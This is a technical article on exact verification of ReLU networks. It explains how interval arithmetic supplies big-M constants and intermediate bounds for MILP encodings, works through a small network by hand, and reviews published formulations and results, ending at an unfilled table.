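# Interval bounds as big-M constants and intermediate bounds in exact neural network verifiers

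## Exact verification of a neural network and the bounds it needs

An exact verifier is a program that decides whether a neural network can violate a stated property anywhere in a given region of inputs. Given enough time, it either proves that no input in the region violates the property or finds a counterexample, an input that does. Verification matters for image classifiers that an attacker might fool with tiny changes to a picture, and for networks that steer physical machines. Many exact verifiers turn the question into an optimization problem and pass it to a general-purpose solver. To write down this problem, they first need a lower and an upper bound on the number that enters each neuron. Interval arithmetic gets these bounds with the least computation, by carrying a range for every number through the network one layer at a time.

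### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(q) = max(0, q), and its input q is called the neuron's pre-activation. If z is the vector of one layer's outputs, and W and b are the next layer's weights and biases, then the next layer's pre-activations are Wz + b and its outputs are ReLU(Wz + b), with ReLU applied to each entry.

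A neuron with a positive pre-activation is on and outputs that value unchanged, while one with a negative pre-activation is off and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function plus a constant. But the pattern changes with the input, and n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns.

The input region is usually a small box around a given input x. The box of radius ε contains every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also restricts the box to valid inputs, so that pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 stay in that range. For a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit and ε = 0.1, each of the 784 pixels can change independently by up to a tenth of the full range.

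Verifiers most often check that the predicted label does not change. A classifier computes one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score, so the label stays the same if every other score stays below the true label's score throughout the box. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form c·z + d ≤ 0 for all inputs in the region, where z is the network's output, c is a fixed vector and d is a fixed number. For a classifier of ten digits, an unchanged label amounts to nine such inequalities.

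Other properties do not involve labels. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. They then had a solver search the states where the pole leans four to five degrees to the right and the cart is near the centre and almost at rest. The solver found no state in which the network did not rate a push to the right at least 100 points above a push to the left.

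### Exact and incomplete verifiers

Searching for counterexamples is much easier than proving that none exist, but a failed search proves little. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight on which a strong gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no change within ε = 0.1 that altered the predicted label. An exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that made the network predict a two.

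Two kinds of verifier can produce proofs. An incomplete verifier computes a region that contains every output the network can produce, and usually other points too. If the whole region satisfies the property, the property holds. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs that violate the property. An exact (or complete) verifier checks the property against only the outputs the network can produce, so it eventually decides every case. This can take a long time, and with a time limit an exact verifier also leaves some cases undecided.

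Tjeng and colleagues evaluated a convolutional network trained to recognize digits robustly at ε = 0.1. An attack found misclassified images in the boxes around 4.11% of the test inputs, and the best earlier incomplete method could not rule such images out for 5.82%. The exact verifier settled every test input and found that 4.38% had misclassified images in their boxes.

### Integer programs, and why the bounds come first

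A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, subject to linear constraints. Solvers handle even large linear programs efficiently. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. In network verification, those variables are restricted to 0 and 1, and each one records whether a particular neuron is on or off. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) note in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* that MILPs are NP-hard and that the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Typical problems are easier than the worst case, however, and solvers have improved. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and hardware have together made MILP solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the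 early 2000s.

To check a property such as "the output y never exceeds 2.5", a verifier can use a MILP solver to maximize y under constraints that describe the network and the input region. The property holds if the maximum is 2.5 or less. Otherwise, the input that attains the maximum is a counterexample.

The solver finds the maximum by branch and bound. It first lets each 0/1 variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program called the LP relaxation. Every solution of the MILP is also a solution of the relaxation, so the relaxation's maximum is never below the true one. If it is 2.5 or less, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks a variable to which the relaxation gave a fractional value, say 0.4, and creates two subproblems, one with the variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. It solves the relaxation of each subproblem, discards the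 subproblem if the relaxation's maximum is 2.5 or less, and splits it further if not. The number of subproblems can double with every undecided neuron, so the search is short only if the relaxations' maxima are close enough to the true ones to end most branches early.

A linear program has no max(0, q) operation, so the standard method expresses each ReLU through a few linear inequalities and a 0/1 variable. Some of these inequalities must apply only when the neuron is on and others only when it is off. Each of them contains a big-M constant, which makes the inequality hold automatically when the 0/1 variable selects the other case. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes this as the most widely used formulation in the literature. The formulation assumes finite lower and upper bounds on the pre-activation, l ≤ q ≤ u, so verification cannot start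 without them.

These pre-activation bounds, also known as intermediate bounds, must hold for every input in the region. If a constant is too small, the program leaves out some of the network's behaviour, and a proof from it may be false. If the constant is needlessly large, the program is still correct, but its LP relaxation becomes weak and the search grows, as Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) point out in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*. Good bounds can also make a 0/1 variable unnecessary, because a neuron with l ≥ 0 is on for the whole region and one with u ≤ 0 is off. Such neurons are called stable, and all others are unstable.

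### Interval arithmetic

Suppose that each output z of one layer lies in a known range, with lower ends l and upper ends u. A pre-activation in the next layer is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a bias. The sum is largest when every output with a positive weight sits at its upper end and every output with a negative weight sits at its lower end. Swapping the ends gives the smallest value. Tjeng and colleagues write this for a whole layer by separating the weight matrix into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, with zeros elsewhere in each. With the bias included, the rule is:

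lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Gowal and colleagues use a form that needs less computation. They replace the two ends of each range by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The bounds on the next layer's pre-activations are then

Wμ + b ± |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The two forms agree. Since W⁺ = (W + |W|)/2 and W⁻ = (W − |W|)/2, the sum W⁺u + W⁻l equals W(u + l)/2 + |W|(u − l)/2, which is Wμ + |W|r. The first form takes four matrix products per layer, the second only two.

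ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so a pre-activation range of [l, u] becomes an output range of [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The next layer takes that range as its input, and the process repeats to the end of the network. This procedure is called interval bound propagation (IBP) in machine learning. Gowal and colleagues note that it takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. Computing bounds with an optimization solver instead requires solving one problem for each end of each neuron's range.

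### A small network, bounded by hand

A network with two inputs and four ReLUs is enough to show what interval arithmetic gets right and what it loses. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], which is the box of radius 1 around the origin. The rest of the network is:

- p1 = x1 + x2 and p2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(p1) and h2 = ReLU(p2)
- q1 = h1 + h2 − 3.5 and q2 = h1 + h2 − 1
- y = ReLU(q1) + ReLU(q2)

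The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

In the first layer, every input has centre 0 and radius 1. The weights are 1 and 1 for p1 and 1 and −1 for p2, so both rows are 1 and 1 in absolute value. Both pre-activations therefore have centre 0 and radius 2, and lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1. The second layer adds them, so the radius is again 2, and the centres are 1 + 1 − 3.5 = −1.5 for q1 and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for q2. Therefore q1 lies in [−3.5, 0.5] and q2 in [−1, 3], and the output is at most 0.5 + 3 = 3.5.

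| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| p1 and p2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h1 and h2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| h1 + h2 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| q1 | [−3.5, 0.5] | [−3.5, −1.5] |
| q2 | [−1, 3] | [−1, 1] |
| y | [0, 3.5] | [0, 1] |

The property holds comfortably, since y never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic alone does not prove it, because 3.5 is above 2.5.

The bounds on p1 and p2 are exact because each input in a box moves independently of the others, so the corner that makes a weighted sum largest is always an allowed input. That corner is (1, 1) for p1 and (1, −1) for p2. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier therefore bounds the first layer with interval arithmetic only, as no slower method could improve on it. The bounds may not be exact if the region is not a box. If the region also limited the total change to |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1, the true maximum of p1 would be 1, but interval arithmetic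 on the enclosing box would still return 2. Cheng and colleagues measure perturbations by this kind of sum.

The bounds in the first layer are also exact only for each neuron separately. No input makes both p1 and p2 equal to 2, since adding the two equations would give 2·x1 = 4, and x1 cannot exceed 1. The pairs (p1, p2) that can occur fill the diamond |p1| + |p2| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the square that the two intervals describe.

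This is where the second layer goes wrong. Its interval calculation treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary freely, though both depend on the same two inputs. So it allows h1 + h2 to reach 4, and the sum really stops at 2. Four cases prove it:

- If p1 and p2 are both positive, then h1 + h2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If only p1 is positive, then h1 + h2 = x1 + x2, again at most 2.
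- If only p2 is positive, then h1 + h2 = x1 − x2, at most 2 as well.
- If neither is positive, the sum is 0.

Every point on the edge x1 = 1 of the box attains the limit of 2. Like branch and bound, the proof fixes which neurons are on, which makes the first layer linear. In the first case, x2 then cancels out, a cancellation that separate ranges for h1 and h2 cannot capture.

All of the error in the final bound comes from this sum. The step from q1 and q2 to y adds none, because q2 is always q1 + 2.5 and the two neurons reach their largest values together. If h1 + h2 could be 4, y would be 3.5. The error also makes the MILP larger. q1 is never above −1.5, so its neuron is off for the whole region, but its interval upper bound is 0.5. A MILP that uses interval bounds therefore needs a 0/1 variable for each of the four neurons, when three would be enough.

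Interval bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from ranges that the previous layer has already widened. Gowal and colleagues say these bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks, and Tjeng and colleagues call them overly conservative in deeper layers.

### Where the bounds entered exact verification

Five groups proposed MILP-based verifiers for ReLU networks within about a year, and they differed considerably on how much effort the bounds deserved. In May 2017, Cheng and colleagues used interval arithmetic, layer by layer, to compute a separate constant for every neuron, and dropped the 0/1 variable wherever the range showed that the neuron was always active or always inactive. They report a speed-up of about two orders of magnitude over a plain MILP encoding, but that figure covers all their encoding techniques, not the interval bounds alone.

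A month later, Lomuscio and Maganti required only a "sufficiently large" constant and handled networks with more than 500 ReLUs. Dutta and colleagues used a very large constant in place of infinity, and mentioned that a smaller one can be estimated quickly from the size of the weights and a box around the inputs. To limit calls to the MILP solver, their tool, Sherlock, first finds a high output value by gradient-based local search. It then uses the solver to check whether any input gives an output higher by a set margin, and if so, resumes the search from that input. For a controller with 500 hidden neurons, Sherlock computed a guaranteed output range of about −2.69 to 3.00.

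Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, found that the bounds a commercial solver computes by propagating the input ranges through the model "can be rather inaccurate". They replaced these bounds by solving two smaller MILPs for each neuron before the main one. Tjeng and colleagues used interval arithmetic first, then solved linear programs only for neurons where a tighter bound could still help. They also computed the bounds over the small box around each test input, a restriction they say the four earlier verifiers did not use. The largest network they verified had 107,496 ReLUs, though the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the test images.

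The leading tools no longer depend on a MILP solver for most of their work. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 edition of the field's annual competition, in which seven tools completed the evaluation and α,β-CROWN placed first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN runs its own branch and bound on graphics processors and computes its bounds mainly by linear bound propagation, which carries linear functions of earlier neurons through the network instead of plain ranges. For smaller networks it still builds a MILP, using intermediate bounds from an optimized version of the same propagation.

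## How interval bounds become big-M constants

The standard big-M encoding uses a neuron's two pre-activation bounds directly as the constants in its inequalities.

### Four inequalities for one ReLU

Take a neuron with pre-activation q, output z = ReLU(q) and valid bounds l < 0 < u, so that the bounds leave open whether it is on or off. A 0/1 variable δ records its state, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The encoding consists of four inequalities:

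- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ q
- z ≤ uδ
- z ≤ q − l(1 − δ)

The big-M constants are u and −l, both positive. If δ = 1, then z ≤ uδ becomes z ≤ u, which is true for every input in the region, and z ≤ q − l(1 − δ) tightens to z ≤ q. If δ = 0, then z ≤ uδ tightens to z ≤ 0, and the other inequality relaxes to z ≤ q − l, which rules out no input because q is never below l.

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that the encoding is exact, meaning that q and z satisfy the four inequalities for some δ if and only if z = ReLU(q) and l ≤ q ≤ u.

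Suppose q and z satisfy the inequalities. If δ = 0, then z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, so z = 0. Since z ≥ q, we also have q ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. If δ = 1, then z ≤ q and z ≥ q, so z = q. Since z ≥ 0, we also have q ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. In both cases, z = ReLU(q).

Now suppose that z = ReLU(q) and l ≤ q ≤ u. If q ≤ 0, let δ = 0. Then z = 0 satisfies the first three inequalities, and the last becomes 0 ≤ q − l, which holds because q ≥ l. If q > 0, let δ = 1. Then z = q, and the only inequality left to check is q ≤ u, which holds by assumption.

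Only the second direction uses the validity of l and u. A wrong constant therefore cannot create a false counterexample, at least in exact arithmetic, because any solution with whole-number δ matches a real computation of the network. It can still lead to a false proof. In the small network bounded by hand above, for example, the true maximum of q2 is 1. Suppose a verifier used 0.5 as its upper constant. The inequalities z ≥ q and z ≤ 0.5δ together imply q2 ≤ 0.5, so the program excludes every input with a larger q2, including (1, 0), where y = 1. The solver would report a maximum of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that y never exceeds 0.75.

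If a verifier's only information about q is that it lies in [l, u], the smallest safe constants are u and −l. With a smaller constant c in place of u, no value of δ works for a neuron at q = u, because δ = 0 requires z = 0 and δ = 1 requires u ≤ c. With a smaller c in place of −l, no value of δ works at q = l, because δ = 0 requires 0 ≤ l + c and δ = 1 requires 0 ≤ l. A smaller constant is safe only if the verifier has better information about q. For example, 1 is a valid constant for q2, but interval arithmetic gives only 3.

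### What the relaxation allows

Branch and bound starts by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1. The inequality z ≤ uδ then means δ ≥ z/u, and z ≤ q − l(1 − δ) means δ ≤ 1 − (z − q)/|l|. A suitable δ exists whenever the lower limit does not exceed the upper one:

z/u ≤ 1 − (z − q)/|l|

Multiplying by u|l| and collecting the terms in z gives

z ≤ u(q − l)/(u − l)

Since z ≥ 0 and z ≥ q, any δ between the two limits also lies between 0 and 1, so the relaxation adds no other constraint. In the plane of q and z, the allowed region is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its base is |l| and its height is u, so its area is u|l|/2. The graph of the ReLU follows the two lower edges. The triangle is the convex hull of this graph over [l, u], the smallest convex region that contains it, so no linear constraints on q and z alone can give a smaller region without excluding points on the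 graph. Tjeng and colleagues note that Ruediger Ehlers had used the same region in a verifier in 2017.

Lowering l or raising u lifts the upper edge at every q between them, so the triangle for a looser interval contains the triangle for a tighter one. Loosening the interval doesn't change the final answer, but it can raise the relaxation's maximum and never lowers it. Tripling both bounds multiplies the triangle's area by nine.

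### The relaxed maximum in the small network

In the first layer of the small network, p1 and p2 lie in [−2, 2], so each triangle has the upper edge p/2 + 1. Adding the two edges gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (p1 + p2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The relaxation thus allows s = h1 + h2 to reach 3, between the true maximum of 2 and the interval bound of 4.

The second layer depends on the constants. With the interval bounds, q1 lies in [−3.5, 0.5] and q2 in [−1, 3]. The triangles allow ReLU(q1) up to 0.5(q1 + 3.5)/4 = s/8 and ReLU(q2) up to 3(q2 + 1)/4 = 3s/4. At s = 3 these upper bounds add up to 2.625, which is slightly too large to prove that y ≤ 2.5.

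A linear program over the relaxed first layer gives better constants. It bounds s above by 3, so q1 ≤ −0.5 and q2 ≤ 2. The neuron for q1 is therefore provably off and drops out of the sum. The triangle relaxation of the neuron for q2 bounds its output by 2(q2 + 1)/3 = 2s/3, so the relaxed maximum is 2.

With the exact constants, q2 ≤ 1 and the upper edge is s/2. Since z ≥ q and z ≤ uδ imply q ≤ u, these constants also limit s to at most 2. The relaxed maximum is therefore 1, the true value.

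| Constants | q1 | q2 | 0/1 variables | Relaxed maximum of y | Splits on q2 to prove y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−3.5, 0.5] | [−1, 3] | 4 | 2.625 | 1 |
| Linear programs | [−3.5, −0.5] | [−1, 2] | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Exact | [−3.5, −1.5] | [−1, 1] | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With interval constants, one split on q2 finishes the proof. If q2's neuron is off, then q2 ≤ 0, so s ≤ 1 and only ReLU(q1) contributes, at most 0.125. If it is on, ReLU(q2) equals q2, which is at most 2, and ReLU(q1) adds at most 0.375, for a total of at most 2.375. Both bounds are below 2.5.

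Splitting on p1 instead would help much less. With p1 off, the relaxed maximum falls to 1.75, but with p1 on, the input (1, 1) still allows s = 3, so the maximum stays at 2.625 and that branch needs another split. With tighter constants, the solver does not have to choose which neuron to split on, a choice that arises at every node of the search in a network with hundreds of undecided neurons.

### One constant per neuron or two

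The encoding above uses u in one inequality and −l in another. According to Tjeng and colleagues, three of the four earlier MILP verifiers used the same constant M = max(−l, u) for both, and only Fischetti and Jo used separate constants. The symmetric version is valid because [−M, M] contains [l, u], but its triangle has corners (−M, 0), (0, 0) and (M, M), with area M²/2 and upper edge (q + M)/2.

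For q1, M is 3.5, the area of the relaxation grows from 0.875 to 6.125, and its upper edge becomes s/2. For q2, M is 3 and the upper edge becomes s/2 + 1. At s = 3, the big-M inequalities alone allow a total of 1.5 + 2.5 = 4, which is looser than the 3.5 that interval arithmetic gave without a solver. A verifier can partly tighten the relaxation by adding each neuron's upper bound as a separate constraint. Then ReLU(q1) is at most 0.5 and the total falls to 3, which is still too high to prove the property.

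The loss is worst for neurons that are almost stable. For a pre-activation range of [−100, 0.1], the triangle with two constants allows an output of about 0.1 at q = 0, where the true output is zero, while the symmetric triangle allows 50. Deep networks tend to have large constants, so a neuron with a lopsided range can greatly loosen the relaxation in the symmetric form.

### Why the constants grow with depth

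Suppose every pre-activation in a layer has the range [−r, r]. ReLU turns this range into [0, r], which has radius r/2. If a neuron in the next layer has n inputs with average absolute weight a, interval arithmetic gives its pre-activation a radius of n·a·r/2, so each layer multiplies the radius by n·a/2.

In the small network, n is 2 and a is 1, so the radius stays at 2. With 50 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.1, each layer multiplies the radius by 2.5, and nine more layers make the ranges about 3,800 times wider. The true ranges usually grow much more slowly. Interval arithmetic overestimates them because it ignores, at every layer, that the neurons share inputs.

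*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* reports measurements on 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, each trained to imitate one of three test functions of two variables. In a network with ten hidden layers, the interval constants grew exponentially from layer to layer. Linear programs cut the constants in the last layer by roughly two orders of magnitude, but the tightened constants still grew exponentially. The typical gain was much smaller. Across all networks, linear programs reduced the average width of the ranges to about 54% of the interval width. The input region was the function's whole domain, not the small box around one input used in a verification query. Ranges widen from layer to layer in the same way in both settings, but a small box starts with narrower ranges and leaves more neurons stable.

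The measurements also confirm that the constants depend heavily on the size of the weights. Training with an L1 penalty of 10⁻⁵ on the absolute values of the weights reduced the average interval width to about 5% of its former value. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the intervals 13 to 15 times wider. With a clipped ReLU, whose output cannot exceed a fixed cap, the constants stayed roughly level from layer to layer, but each clipped neuron needs two 0/1 variables instead of one.

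A large constant is not necessarily loose. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10 shrinks that neuron's constants tenfold without changing the function the network computes. The researchers chose such factors by optimization and reduced the average width to 39% of its original value, but the solver's running time fell by only about 6%. A large speedup should not be expected, because q, z, l and u in the triangle relaxation all shrink by the same factor, so in exact arithmetic the relaxation's maximum stays the same. The relaxation weakens when a range is wide relative to the values the neuron actually takes, and rescaling does not change that ratio.

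### Bounds for the box or for all valid inputs

Bounds computed over all valid inputs also hold over any smaller box within that set. A verifier could therefore compute the constants once, reuse them for every test image, and add the perturbation limits only to the final program. The answers would still be correct, and the verifier would save time on every image after the first.

Constants computed from the full valid pixel range would be far too wide for any particular image. A pixel scaled from 0 to 1 has a valid range of width 1. At ε = 0.1, its range in the box around the image has width 0.2, or only 0.1 if the pixel is completely black or white. All ranges in the first layer are therefore five to ten times wider than necessary, and the bounds for deeper layers are computed from them.

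In the small network, on the box of radius 0.1 around the input (0.5, 0), interval arithmetic puts p1 and p2 in [0.3, 0.7], so both neurons are on. It puts q1 in [−2.9, −2.1], so that neuron is off. Only q2, in [−0.4, 0.4], needs a 0/1 variable. The relaxed maximum of y is 0.3, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

If the constants come from the whole square [−1, 1]² and only the inputs are restricted to the box, all four neurons need a 0/1 variable again. The relaxation then allows s up to x1 + 2 = 2.6 and y up to 7s/8 = 2.275. A solver with these constants would have to search to prove y ≤ 0.5, while the box constants prove it without search. When Tjeng and colleagues removed either asymmetric constants or the restriction to the box from their verifier, it became more than ten times slower.

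### Is the encoding at fault?

One could argue that the problem lies in the big-M encoding itself, and that better constants reduce it without removing its cause. The triangle is the convex hull of a ReLU if only the interval of q is known. But q is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the triangle ignores which outputs produced it. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding is no longer sharp once this dependence is taken into account.

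*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, by Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, gives the example of a neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), with x1 and x2 in [0, 1]. Its pre-activation lies in [−1.5, 0.5]. At the input (1, 0), the pre-activation is −0.5 and the output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.25. This is because −0.5 lies midway between −1.5 and 0.5, and the outputs at those two ends average 0.25. The neuron reaches those ends only at the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), not (1, 0). The output z satisfies z ≤ 0.5·x2 for every input in the square, and adding this inequality forces z to be 0 at (1, 0).

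The error of the triangle relaxation can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a neuron sums n inputs, each between −γ and γ, with half of them at γ and the other half at −γ. The pre-activation is 0, and the convex hull over the inputs allows only an output of 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to γn/2.

Anderson and colleagues describe two ways to get the hull over the inputs. One is the extended formulation, which gives each neuron two copies of its input vector, one for the off case and one for the on case, that add up to the real input. If the inputs have bounds L and U, the off copy must lie between L(1 − δ) and U(1 − δ), and the on copy between Lδ and Uδ. The relaxation is as tight as possible for a single neuron. But even though the second copy follows from the first, each neuron still adds one variable for every input. For a layer with 800 inputs and 100 neurons in the networks they tested,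 the extended formulation needs 80,100 continuous variables, while big-M needs 100.

The alternative keeps the big-M variables and adds inequalities on the individual inputs, one for each subset of a neuron's inputs, so a neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ of them. The solver does not need them all, because a calculation linear in n finds the one that the current relaxed solution violates most. The solver adds that inequality as a cut and continues.

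In the small network, two such inequalities repair the whole first layer:

- h1 ≤ 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1
- h2 ≤ 1 − x2, for the same kind of reason

Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, the exact maximum, which the triangle relaxation did not reach. With the interval constants in the second layer, the relaxed maximum of y becomes 7/8 · 2 = 1.75, below the 2 that big-M gives with constants from linear programs, and the property can be proved without a split. The objection is therefore partly right, because in this network a stronger encoding of the first layer lowers the relaxed maximum more than one round of tightening the second.

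However, it still needs good bounds. In both versions, L and U are bounds on the previous layer's outputs, and the verifier has to obtain them. Anderson and colleagues name interval arithmetic as one efficient source, and call variable bounds "absolutely essential for ensuring reasonable dual bounds" (the limits that a relaxation proves). If the verifier knew only that h1 and h2 lie in [0, 4], not [0, 2], the relaxed maximum would be 2.875 even with the strongest formulation for every neuron, and the verifier would again need a split to complete the proof.

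Anderson and colleagues tested the formulations on two handwritten-digit classifiers with the same architecture, one trained with an L1 penalty and one without. For each network they posed 100 verification problems at ε = 0.1, with a 30-minute limit on each. The table gives average times as shifted geometric means, which keep a few very slow problems from dominating.

| Formulation | Standard training | Training with L1 penalty |
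|---|---|---|
| Big-M | 1,233 s | 994 s |
| Extended | 890 s | 1,253 s |
| Big-M with added cuts | 174 s | 14 s |

The extended formulation has the tightest relaxation of any single-neuron encoding, but it performed worse than plain big-M on the network with the penalty. Its linear programs are much larger, so each node of the search takes longer. Cuts worked well on both networks and made the solver about 70 times faster on the one with the penalty.

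*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, by Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues, proposes a compromise between big-M and the convex hull. It divides the terms of a neuron's weighted sum into groups and adds one variable per group. The formulation is equivalent to big-M with a single group and gives the convex hull over the inputs with one group per input. Splitting a group always makes the relaxation tighter and the program larger.

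Two groups clearly outperformed big-M on most of their verification problems. For one convolutional network that classifies small colour photographs, the solver settled 72 problems within an hour each with two groups, against 40 with big-M. With four groups it settled only 35, so here too a tighter relaxation could take more time than it saved.

This formulation needs a lower and an upper bound for every group, as well as for the whole neuron. Tsay and colleagues compute them with interval arithmetic or, with more computation, linear programs, and warn that weak bounds weaken the model further with each layer. In their verification experiments, they used linear programs for all formulations, including big-M, and the tighter bounds helped every one. When they grouped inputs poorly, for example at random, big-M with these bounds outperformed the partitioned formulation.

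## Stable neurons and tightening bounds in stages

Stronger encodings help with neurons that can be on or off depending on the input. If the bounds prove that a neuron stays on one side of zero throughout the region, the program does not need to encode both cases, so the verifier can remove that neuron's 0/1 variable.

### What leaves the program

The big-M encoding gives every unstable neuron (l < 0 < u) a 0/1 variable δ and four inequalities between its pre-activation q and its output z. For a stable neuron, how much of this encoding a verifier can delete depends on which side of zero q stays on.

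If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and z = 0, so the verifier can remove the whole neuron from the program. It can delete δ, all four inequalities, and z, because a zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums. It can also delete q and the equation that defines it, because no other part of the program uses q.

If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and z = q. The verifier can again drop δ and the four inequalities, but the neuron's weighted sum still feeds into the next layer. The verifier can keep z as a variable with one equation, or substitute the sum into the next layer. Substitution removes a variable, but it can replace a single term in each of the next layer's sums with hundreds. If every neuron in a layer is always on, the layer is linear and the verifier can merge it with the next one by multiplying the two weight matrices.

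Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, treat the two cases more symmetrically. They use networks in place of complicated functions inside larger optimization problems. They write each pre-activation as z − s, a positive part minus a negative part, at least one of which must be zero. A neuron that is always on has δ = 1 and s = 0, and one that is always off has δ = 0 and z = 0.

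Each deleted 0/1 variable halves the number of on/off patterns that a search may have to cover. In the small network above, with all inputs in [−1, 1], removing q1's neuron cuts them from 16 to 8. On the box of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0), where only q2's neuron is unsettled, substituting p1 and p2 into the second layer gives h1 + h2 = 2·x1, so the network reduces to y = ReLU(2·x1 − 1). The substitution also narrows the range of q2 from [−0.4, 0.4] to [−0.2, 0.2], because x2 cancels.

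Stability therefore depends on the region as well as the neuron. Enlarging a region can make a stable neuron unstable, but never the reverse.

### Stable in fact and proved stable

A verifier can treat a neuron as stable only if the neuron's bounds prove it. For example, q1's neuron is off for every input in the full square. Interval arithmetic does not prove this, but a linear program does.

Two inputs are enough to prove that a neuron is unstable. In the small network, (1, 0) gives q2 = 1 and (0, 0) gives q2 = −1, so no method can remove q2's 0/1 variable for this region. If a neuron's bounds straddle zero and the verifier has no such pair of inputs, it cannot determine whether the neuron changes state or the bounds are just loose.

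The difference between the two can be large. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) compared several bounding methods on 85 problems from a verification competition, all on fully connected digit classifiers with 256 neurons per hidden layer. The table shows how many neurons each method settled per problem, out of an average of 756.

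| Method | Always off | Always on | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 118 | 4 | 634 |
| CROWN | 436 | 19 | 302 |
| α-CROWN | 467 | 20 | 269 |
| MILP for each bound | 622 | 32 | 102 |

CROWN is the best-known form of linear bound propagation, and α-CROWN is a version that tunes its linear functions by gradient steps. The networks and input regions are the same in every row, so interval arithmetic failed to identify at least 530 stable neurons per problem. The true number may be higher, because each MILP had a 30-second time limit and may have missed stable neurons among the last 102. About 95% of the neurons that the MILPs settled are always off, which is the case that removes the most from the program.

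### Maximum units and output labels

Some networks also contain units that output the largest of several inputs, y = max(x1, …, xm), for example to summarize a patch of an image. Tjeng and colleagues encode such a unit with one 0/1 variable per input, where a_i = 1 selects input i and exactly one a_i equals 1. For each input the program contains

- y ≥ x_i
- y ≤ x_i + (1 − a_i)(U_i − l_i)

where l_i is the lower bound of x_i and U_i is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. If a_i = 1, the two inequalities force y = x_i. If a_i = 0, the second one allows y up to at least U_i, which is enough because another input supplies the maximum. So U_i − l_i is a big-M constant, and it too shrinks as the bounds improve.

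An input to a max unit can be dropped from the program if its upper bound is no greater than another input's lower bound. For example, if three inputs have the ranges [2, 5], [0, 1.5] and [1, 4], the second can never be the maximum because it is at most 1.5 and the first is at least 2. The other two then need only one 0/1 variable to select between them. If only one input is left, the unit's output equals that input. The rule for ReLUs is a special case, since a ReLU is the maximum of q and 0. The input q drops out if u ≤ 0, and 0 drops out if l ≥ 0.

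The same rule applies to the labels of a classifier. A wrong label cannot be predicted if its upper bound lies below the lower bound of some other label, so the verifier removes it from the problem. If all nine wrong labels of a digit classifier are removed, the bounds alone are enough to prove the property.

Comparing two separate ranges can miss an option that always loses. Suppose that q1 and q2 in the small network were the scores of two labels. Their interval ranges, [−3.5, 0.5] and [−1, 3], overlap, so the rule does not eliminate the first label. But q2 − q1 is always 2.5, because h1 and h2 cancel. Bounding this difference directly takes one more pass of interval arithmetic and shows that the first label always loses.

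### How many neurons settle

Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds with interval arithmetic and then linear programs, and counted the neurons that these bounds proved stable on handwritten digits at ε = 0.1. They used eight processor cores and a 2017 version of the solver Gurobi, so the absolute times are only of historical interest. All figures are averages per test image.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels eliminated | Time |
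|---|---|---|---|---|---|
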